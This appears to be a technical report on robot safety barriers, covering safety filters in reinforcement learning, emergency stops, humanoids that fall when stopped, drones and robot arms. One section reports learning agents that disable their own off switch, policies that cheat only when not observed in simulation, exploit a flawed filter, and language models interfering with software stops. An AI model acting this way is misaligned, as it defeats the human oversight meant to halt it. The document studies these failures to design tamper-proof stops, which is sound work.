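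A command can also change after it passes the check. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, describes devices that an attacker can connect to a motor's data cable to alter commands on the way. It lists brakes and safety-rated stop circuits as safeguards that can still prevent harm.

Ordinary design choices can leave the same gap without any attacker. *Compute Regeneration through Re-Productization* (2026) describes a service robot built around a retired AI chip. Its main computer limits how far each command may turn the motor, but the motor's firmware accepts any 16-bit number, up to 65,535. The messages have no checksum (a number calculated from the data), so the firmware can't detect a damaged command. The paper recommends moving the limit into the firmware and adding the missing checks.

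*PhyAgentOS* (2026), a software system for robots, divides safety checks better. It screens every action for impossible values and excessive speed, but keeps the robot's built-in limits near the actuators and gives them final authority.

Two designs from 2026 would move more of the enforcement into circuits, but their publications present no working hardware. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) describes an analogue board between a drone's flight controller and the electronics that drive its motors. Simple circuits on the board would compare thrust, tilt, distance to obstacles, current and temperature with fixed thresholds, and any of these circuits could reduce or block a command. Because the board would run no code, a software attack could not reprogram it.

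In *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems*, Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026) propose an FPGA that would release a group's actions only if the information behind them was recent and any required human approval had arrived. They state that they have no complete prototype and no measurements. The November simulation tested a software model of the analogue board, and the model left out the board's thrust limiter and temperature protection.

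### What the guarantee assumes

A proof that a Simplex system is safe holds only if the sensors are correct, the model matches the machine, disturbances stay within known bounds, and the backup works.

The cart can hit the wall if one of these conditions fails. On a wet floor, for example, its brakes might slow it by only 2 metres per second squared. If the monitor still switched at 0.6 metres, the cart would hit the wall at 1.4 metres per second, even though every part of the safeguard had worked as designed. Engineers can allow for such errors by using the worst plausible values. With the weaker brakes, a sensor that may read 10 centimetres too far, and a floor that slopes down by 1 in 20, the switching distance grows to about 1.5 metres. With margins that wide, the cart has to drive more slowly in a small room.

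Accurate sensors can also miss a hazard. In an early version of the drone simulation, Borghoff and colleagues saw two drones collide while the drones' monitors were running. Each drone had only one distance sensor, which faced forward, and the drones approached each other from above, below and the side. One monitor detected the tilt after the impact, but it responded by holding position, which cannot right an overturned drone.

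A monitor can fail if its clock stops. Borghoff and colleagues programmed their monitor to reject old sensor readings. When they held its clock at zero, the monitor blocked every command and the vehicle never left the ground. When they froze the clock at a plausible later time and cut off the sensors, the monitor kept using the last readings as if they were new. A separate timer on the safety board would prevent both failures, and the proposed analogue circuits would not need a clock.

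The backup can cause an accident if it acts on bad information. If the F-16's navigation unit failed, the ground-avoidance system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore made it check the equipment it relies on and stay inactive after a fault. That is reasonable with a pilot on board, but it would leave a machine run by a neural network with no protection. Such a machine needs a second backup or a rule that stops it from operating while the first is inactive.

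Backups can also conflict with each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted area. If separate systems handle the two dangers, one has to take priority, and the aircraft may cross the boundary while it climbs to avoid the ground.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a proof can depend on its assumptions. In its design for self-driving cars, a conventional lidar program detects obstacles, and the car brakes if the neural network has missed one. The program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle only if the obstacle is tall enough for its distance, which limits how fast the car may go. By the same reasoning, a cart whose sensor is reliable only up to 1 metre must stay below about 2.6 metres per second.

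To avoid braking for obstacles in neighbouring lanes, the safety program also uses the neural network's estimate of where the lanes are. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee against missed obstacles still holds if the lane estimate is correct, the sensors and brakes work, and the obstacles do not move. They argue that a car with a wrong lane estimate is in danger anyway. That is true, but the safety program may now also ignore an obstacle directly ahead because of the error. In their tests, one network produces both the lane estimate and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar. A single confusing scene could therefore make both wrong at once, and by their own analysis the car is then more likely to fail than if the safety program had ignored the network.

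## How a learned controller adapts to a barrier

A barrier that corrects a learned controller's commands changes the feedback the controller gets, because the machine carries out the corrected command instead of the original. In the last section's example, a network commanded 2 metres per second and a filter let the cart move at about 1.36. If the network is still training, it learns from what happens at 1.36. If it trained without the filter, its commands suit a cart that moves faster than this one.

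Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out commands, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy (the rule that turns observations into commands) to earn more. Developers can put the barrier in the training, in the finished machine, or in both. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, compared these arrangements on a simulated drone that had five seconds to fly a figure of eight. At each of 250 steps it could earn up to 1 point for staying close to the path. The path ran slightly outside the permitted region, so the drone could not follow it exactly without breaking the limits. The filter was a predictive one that looked 20 steps ahead. Policies that trained with the filter also lost points for each correction, depending on its size and on a cost factor:

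| Training | Score with the filter | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, cost factor 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, cost factor 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, cost factor 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, cost factor 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

### Adding the barrier after training

A policy trained without a filter keeps sending the commands that worked before the filter was added. Near a limit, the filter has to correct it repeatedly, which causes chatter. Adding the filter lowered the simulated drone's score by about 10%. On a real drone, over five flights each, the policy trained without the filter averaged 263.5 points out of 375, and the best filter-trained policy averaged 316.1.

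Another remedy is to penalize the policy during training whenever it leaves the permitted region. A policy trained this way, without the filter, scored 311.7 on the real drone. The best policy of this kind in simulation scored 210.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from teaching the policy where the limits were.

The gap was wider in a harder task, described in Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Turning Safety into Competence*. Two simulated four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a small field, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. When the researchers added a learned safety filter to four kinds of policy that had trained without one, the share of games without a violation rose by up to 22 percentage points, but win rates moved by at most 7 points and none exceeded 54%. Policies that had trained with the filter won 76.5% of their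 games. In a version with a fixed attacker and defender, adding the filter cut one policy's win rate from 68% to 46% without making it any safer. Wu and colleagues explain that the policies trained without the filter repeatedly proposed unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting them.

With an interlock that stops the machine, the same mismatch causes needless stops. An arm that learned to reach at 0.5 metres per second will trip a speed limit of 0.25 on almost every reach. These stops waste time and can invalidate the interlock's reliability rating, which may assume that trips are rare.

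### Training with the barrier in place

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a policy need not end up worse when a filter restricts its training, although many researchers had assumed it would. They consider a perfect filter, which passes every command that keeps the machine recoverable and replaces every other command with one that does.

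The filter never changes the commands of the best policy that stays within the recoverable states. That policy gets the same reward with the filter as without it, so training with the filter can find a policy at least that good. Any policy found this way is safe once the filter has corrected its commands, so it can't get more reward than the best safe policy. The best policy that training with the filter can find therefore gets the same reward as the best safe policy.

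The proof requires several conditions:

- The filter is perfect and stays the same over time.
- Every training run starts in a recoverable state.
- The machine's behaviour and the reward rule don't change, and the reward has an upper and a lower bound.
- The learning algorithm would converge without the filter.
- The finished machine uses the same filter.

The comparison is also only with the best safe policy. An unsafe one might earn more.

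Few real barriers are perfect in this sense. In the last section, a monitor that ignored the proposed command had to act 1.2 metres from the wall, although the cart could have stopped from 0.6 metres. Such a monitor blocks many safe commands, and training cannot teach the controller to work in the space the monitor rules out.

Oh and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car with two approximate filters. One used a neural network to estimate whether the car was still recoverable, and it allowed some violations. The other simulated ahead to check that the car could still come to rest, and it allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. With either filter, the final scores matched or exceeded those of policies trained without one.

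Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, extended the approach to a humanoid with 29 joints, using a neural network as the filter. On a simulated car that had to circle quickly without leaving its permitted area, the policy scored 19.20 when it trained with the filter and 8.96 when the filter was added only after training. The simulated humanoid had to walk without entering areas reserved for people. The policy trained with the filter kept it out of them in 99.95% of 4,096 runs and earned 97% of an unfiltered policy's reward. A conventional filter, added to a policy trained without it, kept the humanoid out in 99.71% of runs with practically the same reward. The difference is small, about 2 failed runs against 12, and the two systems differed in their filters as well as their training. The researchers also ran the policy on a real humanoid but report no success rates.

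Training through a flawed filter can teach a policy to exploit the flaw. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a mass moved along a line with limits at −1 and 1, but the reward was highest at −2 and 2. One filter wrongly assumed that the mass could change speed instantly. At a cautious setting, a policy trained through this filter stayed within the limits in 99.95% of runs. At a bolder setting, it broke them in every run and earned more reward than any safe controller could. Reinforcement learning favors behavior that earns more reward, whether that comes from doing the task better or from exploiting an error in the filter.

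### Taking the barrier away

A policy that trains with a filter may come to depend on it, as the drone policies with the two lowest cost factors did. During training, an unsafe command near the limit still led to safe flight and a good reward because the filter braked the drone. The reward therefore did little to train the policy to brake on its own.

One way to avoid this misleading signal is to remove unsafe options before the policy chooses. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) offer both this method and the usual one, which replaces unsafe choices after the policy makes them. They warn that replacement can bias learning. They demonstrate removal in small grid worlds, where a program can list every option. A physical barrier can't remove options in advance because it acts only after the controller has sent a command.

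Policies trained with a safety layer don't always come to depend on it. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) covers 880 experiments with simulated pendulums and spacecraft. In one group, policies trained with a safety layer docked a spacecraft successfully in 92% of tests with the layer on and 34% with it off. Policies trained in the same way to balance a pendulum succeeded every time, with the layer on or off. Even when policies for the same task differed only in the random seed used for training, some became dependent and others didn't. Dependence was less common when the policy lost points each time the layer intervened.

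Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, separated the effect of the filter from that of the penalty. Their simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles in about 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

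A policy trained with only the filter did worse once the filter was removed than a policy that had never had one. Training with the penalty alone worked almost as well as training with both, although the combination did better under random disturbances (91.7% against 87.6%). Yang and colleagues then ran a humanoid without any filter, and it avoided obstacles and climbed steps 30 centimetres high. They propose this approach as a way to avoid needing a filter on the finished robot, which has noisy sensors and a small computer. But about 7% of unfiltered runs in simulation still failed, which is far too many for a machine near people.

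A penalty also has to suit the learning algorithm. In *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026), a simulated controller chose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. It lost 100 points whenever the safety layer overrode it and 1,000 if the run ended in failure, and it earned points for waiting longer. PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from its latest attempts, either acted as often as it could or kept triggering the safety layer. Two algorithms that store past experience and reuse it did much better, and one of them never triggered the layer in its final tests. Haroon and colleagues think that stored experience makes it easier to learn from rare, large penalties. PPO did learn from penalties on the drone, where they grew with the size of the correction, so the fixed penalty for each override may have been part of the problem.

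If a barrier breaks or someone removes it, a controller that depends on it will often send dangerous commands, because it was already sending them and the barrier was keeping them from doing harm. Engineers should therefore test a finished policy in simulation with the barrier switched off to estimate how much harm a single hardware failure could do.

### From a software filter to a hard cut-off

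All the filters in these experiments were software, and the four-legged robot's filter ran on the same small computer as its policy. Most of the filters corrected a command and let the task continue, whereas a fuse or a latched emergency-stop circuit stops the task until a person intervenes.

The reasoning behind the proof partly applies to cut-offs. Suppose a machine is safe at rest and its cut-off trips only on commands that a perfect filter would replace. The best safe policy never trips the cut-off, so that policy remains available. A policy that does trip it earns no reward afterwards, so tripping can't be worthwhile as long as continuing would earn some. Real cut-offs trip earlier to leave a margin, and the machine loses any reward it could have earned within that margin.

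A controller can learn to trigger its own emergency stop if continuing loses more points than stopping. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every second it takes over a 30-second job and gets no bonus for finishing. Doing the job loses 30 points, while hitting the emergency stop after two seconds loses 2, so the best policy is to hit the stop. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* warns of this problem. Its pendulum earned an extra 5 points per step so that staying upright was nearly always worth more than ending the run. For the robot, a 100-point penalty for hitting the emergency stop would also work.

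The experiments closest to a hard cut-off end a training run at the first violation. In tests by Oh and colleagues, policies trained this way broke the rules less and less often, but had more violations in total than policies with a filter. In the even version of the robot game, they avoided violations in 84% of games and won 56%, compared with 90% and 76.5% for policies that trained and played with the filter. Ending the run teaches some caution, but doesn't show the policy what it should have done instead. On a real machine, someone also has to reset the circuit after every trip. Simulating the cut-off during training is more practical, and the simulation should include the delay and keep the machine off after a trip.

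### A policy that leans on an end stop

Suppose a carriage on a rail pushes boxes to a chute at 0.8 metres, and a steel stop with a rubber face stands at 1 metre. The developer assumes that further is better and gives the carriage x points per second, where x is its position in metres. The best policy is to drive into the stop and keep pushing, which earns 1 point per second. If the carriage can hold a position only to within 2 centimetres, staying clear of the stop means aiming for 0.98 metres, which earns 0.98 points per second. The stop positions the carriage more accurately than the policy can, without reducing the reward. The motor then pushes against the stop all day, which heats the windings and works the stop's bolts loose.

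One fix is to penalize each intervention, but the developer has to decide what counts as one. A single penalty of 0.5 points per contact doesn't help, because leaning on the stop for a minute still earns 60 − 0.5 = 59.5 points, while standing clear earns 58.8. If every control cycle in contact counts as an intervention, and the penalties add up to 0.1 points per second, leaning earns 0.9 points per second and standing clear earns 0.98. Any penalty above 0.02 points per second is enough here. The training program has to detect contact, which is easy in simulation but requires a switch on a real stop. Too high a penalty makes a policy overly cautious, which is probably why the drone's score fell to 202.4 at the highest cost factor.

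The other repair, which is better where the task allows it, is to keep the limit away from the optimum. If the reward is 1 − |x − 0.8|, the carriage earns 1 point per second at the chute and 0.8 at the stop. Moving past the chute towards the stop then lowers the reward, so the carriage needs no contact switch and behaves the same if the stop is missing. If the chute were at 1 metre, the developer could move the stop to 1.2 metres, provided nobody could stand in the extra space. A furnace that works best at its highest safe temperature can't have its limit raised, so it needs the penalty for reaching the limit instead.

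### Stops within the controller's reach

A controller that is penalized for interventions can avoid the penalty by behaving well, but also by disabling whatever intervenes. A stop that interrupts a rewarding task gives the controller the same incentive to disable it, even without a penalty.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied which learning algorithms respond to this incentive. In one small grid world, a supervisor may halt the program on its way to a goal unless it first detours to disable its off switch. Two of the four algorithms tested learned to disable the switch, and the other two left it alone.

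The algorithms behaved differently because of how they value a situation. Q-learning, one of the two that left the switch alone, adds the immediate reward to the value of the best next action, as though that action would certainly be carried out. This calculation leaves out interruptions, so Q-learning gains nothing by preventing them. A version of another algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the action that actually followed, so it assigns lower values to places where the supervisor intervenes and a higher value to disabling the switch. Evolution strategies, which keep the policies that earn the most total reward, also learned to disable it.

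In another test, the supervisor first ran the policy in a simulation and aborted the real task if the policy cheated in the simulation. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that cheated only in the real task. A safety check based on a controller's simulated behaviour could fail in the same way.

Choosing an algorithm that ignores interruptions only partly solves the problem. Such an algorithm may keep pushing against a barrier because it doesn't take the barrier into account. In another test, the two algorithms that left the off switch alone also walked into a hazard that scrambled their later commands. Langlois and Everitt's proofs assume that the algorithm tries every action in every situation infinitely many times, which no robot can do.

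Language models given access to a machine's own software have sometimes interfered with a stop implemented there, so the problem extends beyond reinforcement learning in toy worlds. Designers should therefore keep the stop's switch, wiring, settings and power supply where no command from the controller can affect them. A robot's arm should also be unable to press the reset button, cover the scanner or push a gate shut. The controller may need a signal that the stop has tripped, but that signal should travel over a one-way connection from the stop.

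## Machines that are not safe when stopped

A stop that the controller cannot interfere with protects people only if the machine is harmless once it has stopped. A fixed arm usually is, because its brakes hold it in place when the power goes off. Such a machine is fail-passive, meaning that it reaches its safe state and stays there without power. A walking robot's safe state is standing balanced, which is an active safe state because it lasts only while the robot's motors, sensors and control program keep working.

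The difference depends on what the machine is doing as well as on how it is built:

| Machine and situation | If the power goes off | Safe state | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm with spring-applied brakes | The brakes hold it | Still, power off | Fail-passive |
| Wheeled cart on a level floor | It rolls to a halt | Still, power off | Fail-passive |
| Humanoid sitting on the floor | An arm may sag | Sitting, power off | Fail-passive |
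| Humanoid in mid-step | It falls | Standing balanced | Active |
| Drone in the air | It drops | Hovering, then landed | Active until it lands |

A stopped insulin pump harms its user more slowly, and a later section deals with it.

The contactors that make a factory arm safe by cutting its power would make a standing humanoid or a flying drone fall. If a humanoid that weighs 35 kilograms and stands 1.3 metres tall topples like a rigid pole of length L, its head hits the floor at √(3gL), or about 6 metres per second. Its centre of mass drops by about 60 centimetres, which releases about 206 joules. Under the contact limits for industrial robots, a person's chest may absorb at most 1.57 joules from a brief blow, so even 1% of the fall's energy would be too much. A 2-kilogram drone that falls 50 metres hits the ground with up to 981 joules.

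### A humanoid in a certified cell

Ding and colleagues at Siemens tried to find where the usual safety calculation fails for a walking robot. They built a work cell around a Unitree G1, a small commercial humanoid, which picked up a one-inch cube at one station, carried it to another and put it down. The workspace measured 3 by 1.5 metres, with a conveyor closing off most of its edge and a light curtain guarding the open side.

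When something breaks the curtain's beams or someone presses the emergency stop, an input module passes the signal to a safety controller. The controller sends a stop message to the robot by radio, using PROFIsafe, an industrial protocol that numbers each message, checks it for damage and runs a watchdog timer. A program on the robot then sends a halt command to the balancing policy, the software that keeps the robot upright. The robot stands still until an operator confirms on a panel that it may continue. If messages stop arriving, the watchdog triggers the same halt.

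Every part up to and including the safety controller is a certified product whose reliability engineers can calculate by standard methods. In the Siemens reference circuit from the section on interlocks, two contactors then cut the power. In the humanoid, the program that receives the stop message and the manufacturer's balancing policy take the place of the contactors. Nobody has established a failure rate for either, so the safety function as a whole has no PFHD and no performance level, however good the light curtain is. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap.

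The receiving program also runs on the robot's ordinary onboard computer, alongside the balancing policy. This gives the safety controller a standard interface to the robot, but if that computer freezes, the robot may lose its balance and its ability to respond to a stop command at the same time.

Ding and colleagues tentatively liken the robot's stop to category 1, which ends with the power off. It seems closer to category 2, because the motors have to stay on to keep the robot standing, but category 2 is not allowed for an emergency stop.

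### How far a person walks before the robot stops

The study breaks the response into six steps, combining data-sheet values, configured limits and measurements:

| Step | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 |
| Safety controller decides | 15–40 |
| Radio carries the message | 30–39, or up to 192 if the link fails |
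| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 |

With a working radio link, the longest delays add up to about 1.1 seconds. The robot takes up to 1 second to stop and the certified equipment adds only 0.1 second, so a faster light curtain would hardly help. If the link fails just as somebody steps through the curtain, the watchdog's 192-millisecond delay replaces the normal radio delay and the total rises to 1.27 seconds.

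A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.76 metres in 1.1 seconds, which is more than the width of the cell. The distance is about 2 metres with the failed link, and was 48 centimetres for the fixed machine in the earlier example. A humanoid walking towards the curtain at 0.5 metres per second could add up to 55 centimetres to the 1.76 metres, for a total of about 2.3 metres. Ding and colleagues limit this extra distance by fixing the robot's route and speed. They don't present the result as a certified distance, because the longest measured stop may not be the longest possible.

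They also tested communication failures while the robot was moving. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged its wired connection, and halted the safety controller's processor, with three trials of each. In all 12 trials, the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

That improves on an earlier design of Digit, a humanoid for warehouses and factories. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how Digit fell when it lost contact with a safety controller outside its body. But 12 trials without a fall are statistically compatible with a fall in as many as 22% of stops. All four failures also happened outside the robot, whose own computer and balancing policy kept working, so the trials don't show what happens when the uncertified part fails.

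Ding and colleagues left other measurements to a later study, including how stopping distance grows with walking speed, how often the system stops for no reason, and how many lost radio packets the watchdog can tolerate. They tested only one task in one zone. They also note that a stop during a grasp may leave the object in an unknown position.

### Stopping in mid-step

To slow a walking robot, the floor has to push backwards on its feet. That push also tips the body forward, and the robot's weight resists the tipping only while its centre of mass is behind the front edge of the supporting feet. If h is the height of the centre of mass and d is how far it lies behind that edge, the robot can brake without tipping as long as

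deceleration ≤ g·d/h

With h at 70 centimetres and d at 12, the limit is about 1.7 metres per second squared. If the robot brakes harder, it pivots over its toes. The body also keeps moving forward as it slows, so d shrinks and the robot can brake less and less. In a simple model that keeps the centre of mass at a constant height, the robot can stop without taking another step only if its speed satisfies

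v ≤ d·√(g/h)

This robot can stop without taking a step only if it is moving at 0.45 metres per second or slower. At 1 metre per second, it has to put a foot down about 27 centimetres ahead of its centre of mass, at a point called the capture point.

If the stop signal arrives while both feet are on the floor, one in front of the other, d is large and the robot can brake quickly. If one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step first, and freezing in that position would make it fall. Ding and colleagues conclude that the distance to the light curtain has to allow for the worst moment in the step. They don't report when in the step each of their 12 stops occurred.

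Stopping faster makes a fixed machine safer, but it can make a humanoid fall. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in simulation. On a floor with unusually high friction, the robot's feet could not slip slightly to shed speed, so an abrupt stop tipped it over the edges of its feet. The share of tested moments when a stop would fail rose from 30.5% to 36.8%.

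Gill-Lakhowal (2026) notes in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping an industrial robot partway through a task can create new risks, and recommends withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random points in the task and comparing what it does with the approved plan for ending the task. For a humanoid, this means spreading the test stops over the whole walking step. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of stops end in a fall, engineers would need 299 test stops without a fall.

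### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

Sun and colleagues propose checking continuously whether the robot could still stop safely. In their design, a stop hands the G1 to a fallback controller, which brings it to an upright stance with both feet on the ground. For the robot's current state x, a neural network estimates

V(x) = the probability that a stop ordered now would reach that stance in time, without a fall, a collision or a joint passing its limit

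If the estimate drops below a threshold, the monitor triggers a stop while one is still likely to succeed. The states where the estimate stays above the threshold correspond to the recoverable set in the Simplex architecture. Engineers can calculate that set for a cart, but not exactly for a humanoid with 29 joints, so the network learns to approximate it from examples.

To get the examples, the researchers recorded the robot doing a carrying task, loaded the recorded states into a simulator, ordered a stop from each one and noted whether the stop succeeded. They sampled most densely where an earlier version of the network had made mistakes. In a test entirely in simulation, a network trained on about 7,300 of these examples recognised 87.9% of unsafe states, compared with 78.3% when trained on a similar number of evenly spaced examples from fewer runs.

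On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of unsafe states and raised false alarms on 30.0% of safe ones. The correct answers again came from the simulator, so these figures measure how well the monitor predicts simulated stops. The researchers have not yet connected the monitor to the switch that would trigger a stop.

The task also limits what we can conclude about falling. The simulated robot was standing still, and a stop typically failed because its upper body hit something on the way back to the resting posture. The monitor may therefore have learned much more about arm collisions near a conveyor than about falls in mid-stride. On the high-friction floor, where tipping became more common, it recognised only 74.7% of unsafe states, compared with 88.8% on the normal floor.

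Sun and colleagues nevertheless argue that the monitor can meet SIL 2, the second of four reliability grades in IEC 61508, but their simulation results don't establish this. At its most cautious setting, the monitor recognised 99.4% of unsafe states. SIL 2 requires success at least 99% of the time only for low-demand functions, such as a furnace cut-out. Because this monitor has to judge the robot's state continuously, it must instead have less than one dangerous failure per million hours, a rate that can't be determined from the percentage of states it classifies correctly.

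Ding and colleagues, three of whom also helped develop the monitor, take the more defensible view that it can reduce the risk but can't support certification by itself. False alarms add risk too, because the machine can fall each time it stops unnecessarily. At its most cautious setting, the monitor wrongly flagged 38% of safe states.

### Kneeling and softer falls

A robot that can't stand safely without power can move into a safe pose before powering down. Agility Robotics' third-generation Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, and later one inside the robot that can step in when the main software makes a bad decision. It also added a controlled stop that keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling, as heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains.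 The company still kept every deployed robot behind physical barriers because it judged that these measures did not guarantee people's safety.

Its Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without them. When its sensors detect someone nearby, the robot can stand still, move out of the way or drop to its knees, according to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026).

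If kneeling lowers the robot's centre of mass from 70 centimetres to 35, a later fall releases about half as much energy. Knees and feet together also give wider support than feet alone. If the pose holds without power, the robot is fail-passive and its motors can be switched off. Until it reaches that pose, the balancing policy has to keep working, and the folding legs can trap a foot or a hand. Kneeling also depends on detecting the person early enough. Digit 5 detects people with a neural network, so kneeling does not protect anyone the network fails to recognise.

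A promotional video shows that Digit 5 can kneel, but not how often it fails to. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours. Even if no dangerous failures occurred in that time, we could be 95% confident only that they happen less than once in about 22,000 hours, which is good enough only for performance level a. Those hours also came from earlier models working behind barriers. According to the article, legged humanoids are less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar wheeled robots. On flat floors, a wide wheeled base avoids most of the problem.

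Other researchers try to soften the fall. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that recent work on physical safety includes compliant mechanisms and control methods that cope with falls. A falling robot can bend its knees to lower its body before impact, or land on several points instead of one. But some of this research, including work that Ding and colleagues cite, is meant to protect the robot from damage. An arm extended to break the fall may protect the robot's head but hit a bystander.

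If a relay connects a motor's windings to each other when the power goes off, the motor resists turning even if the computer has failed, and the resistance increases the faster it turns. The legs then fold slowly instead of collapsing. This doesn't stop the robot from toppling sideways, and padding can do little about the impact. To absorb all 206 joules within 5 centimetres, padding would have to push with more than 4,000 newtons on average, while the official limit for a brief blow to the chest is 280 newtons. People therefore need to stay outside the area where the robot could land, which for a robot 1.3 metres tall extends at least 1.3 metres in every direction.

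### The missing standard

No published international standard sets out how a self-balancing industrial robot should stop. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless trucks excludes such machines, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving about, and the one for personal-care robots doesn't cover factories.

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill the gap. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/WD 25785-1* lists it as a working draft in June 2025. A year later, ISO listed it at stage 30.20, a committee draft open for comments. It has to pass at least one more ballot before publication, so manufacturers can't yet certify robots to it.

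The draft covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. It applies to legged and wheeled machines in workplaces that keep the public out. It excludes household robots, flying machines, and robots that a person steers continuously. A second part is to cover how companies install the robots and put them to work.

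### Drones

A drone with a fault can hover or land, but both require working motors and a working flight controller. If the flight controller fails, an independent flight termination device has to end the flight. The device has its own battery, its own radio receiver or sensors, and a switch that cuts power to the rotors. The flight controller should not be able to block it.

The device limits how far a runaway drone can go, but the falling drone endangers anyone below. A drone flying at 10 metres per second at a height of 50 metres takes 3.2 seconds to fall to the ground, and travels up to 32 metres horizontally in that time. The operator has to keep at least that much ground clear in the direction of flight, plus the distance the drone covers before the device acts.

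A parachute reduces the impact. The drone falls at a steady speed once the drag equals its weight:

v = √(2mg / (ρ·C·A))

Here m is the drone's mass, ρ the density of air, C the canopy's drag coefficient and A its area. To come down at 5 metres per second, a 2-kilogram drone needs a canopy of about 0.85 square metres with a drag coefficient of 1.5. It then lands with 25 joules of energy, about the same as in a fall from 1.3 metres. The device has to stop the rotors before it releases the parachute, or the blades may cut the lines.

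A parachute softens a drone's landing but enlarges the area where it may come down, and the canopy needs time to open. If opening takes 1.5 seconds, a hovering drone falls about 11 metres first, so the parachute would not protect a crowd 5 metres below. A drone that starts at 50 metres floats down for about 8 seconds after the canopy opens, during which a wind of 8 metres per second carries it more than 60 metres.

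The circuit design should also account for false alarms. In a factory, either of two channels can be allowed to cut the power, since a needless stop wastes only a few minutes, but on a drone it causes a crash. If each channel trips falsely once in 10,000 hours, a drone that either channel can stop will crash about once in 5,000 hours. Requiring two out of three channels to agree prevents most of these crashes but adds weight. Indoors, a net around the flying area protects people outside it without any electronics.

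### An arm that stops on someone

Even a fail-passive arm can stop in an unsafe position. For example, its brakes might lock while it is pressing a hand against a table and has compressed the flesh by 3 millimetres. At the published stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, the hand would stay under 225 newtons of force until somebody freed it, which exceeds the 140-newton limit for sustained contact.

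Škerlj and Haddadin (2026), in *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, warn of this kind of clamping and propose that the arm yield instead of locking. Their program checks the arm's position, speed and estimated contact force 1,000 times a second. When any of these passes a limit, the program switches to a reflex, such as backing away from the contact. The reflex they tested in collisions makes the motors support only the arm's own weight, so the arm gives way when pushed.

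In 30 trials, a Franka arm struck a rigid surface at 0.09 to 0.26 metres per second, with its reflex set to start at 15 newtons. The reflex relieved the contact force in 0.122 seconds on average, well within the half-second limit for a brief contact.

The switch to the reflex took less than 0.1 milliseconds, compared with about 1.8 for an earlier version and 210 for the widely used ros2_control software. The arm then needs more than 100 milliseconds to yield, so replacing the 210-millisecond switch matters to a trapped person, but the improvement from about 1.8 milliseconds to less than 0.1 makes little difference.

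No reflex can reduce the first peak of force, which comes from the arm's moving mass and is over in 10 to 20 milliseconds. The arm still needs low mass, low speed or padding to limit that peak. Škerlj and Haddadin measured collisions with a hard surface, so the times for a soft hand may differ.

Yielding by reflex is an active safe state, because it needs power, good force estimates and a working program. If the gripper holds a 2-kilogram object that the program doesn't account for, the arm will sink onto the person with a force of roughly 20 newtons. The brakes therefore have to remain as a backup. Since they may clamp the person again when they close, they should preferably be combined with friction clutches like those in Universal Robots' arms.

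## Harm done within the permitted limits

A robot arm that yields on contact can still hand somebody the wrong medicine. If a 5-kilogram arm moving at 0.2 metres per second bumped the person's hand, it would transfer about 0.01 joules, 2% of the permitted limit. Every reading would be normal, because the harm begins only when the person swallows the pills.

A barrier responds to quantities such as force, speed, position and temperature. Whether an action is harmful often depends on facts that these quantities don't reflect:

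| Action | What a barrier can measure | What makes the action harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over a pill bottle | A slow arm and a light load | The pills are someone else's |
| Starting a microwave | A light push on a button, with the door shut | There is a metal spoon inside |
| Putting a pan on a low table | A gentle, level movement, touching nobody | The pan is hot and a toddler can reach it |
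| Parking in a doorway | No speed and no force | It is the only way out |
| Peeling a label off a canister | A small pull | The canister holds a caustic chemical |

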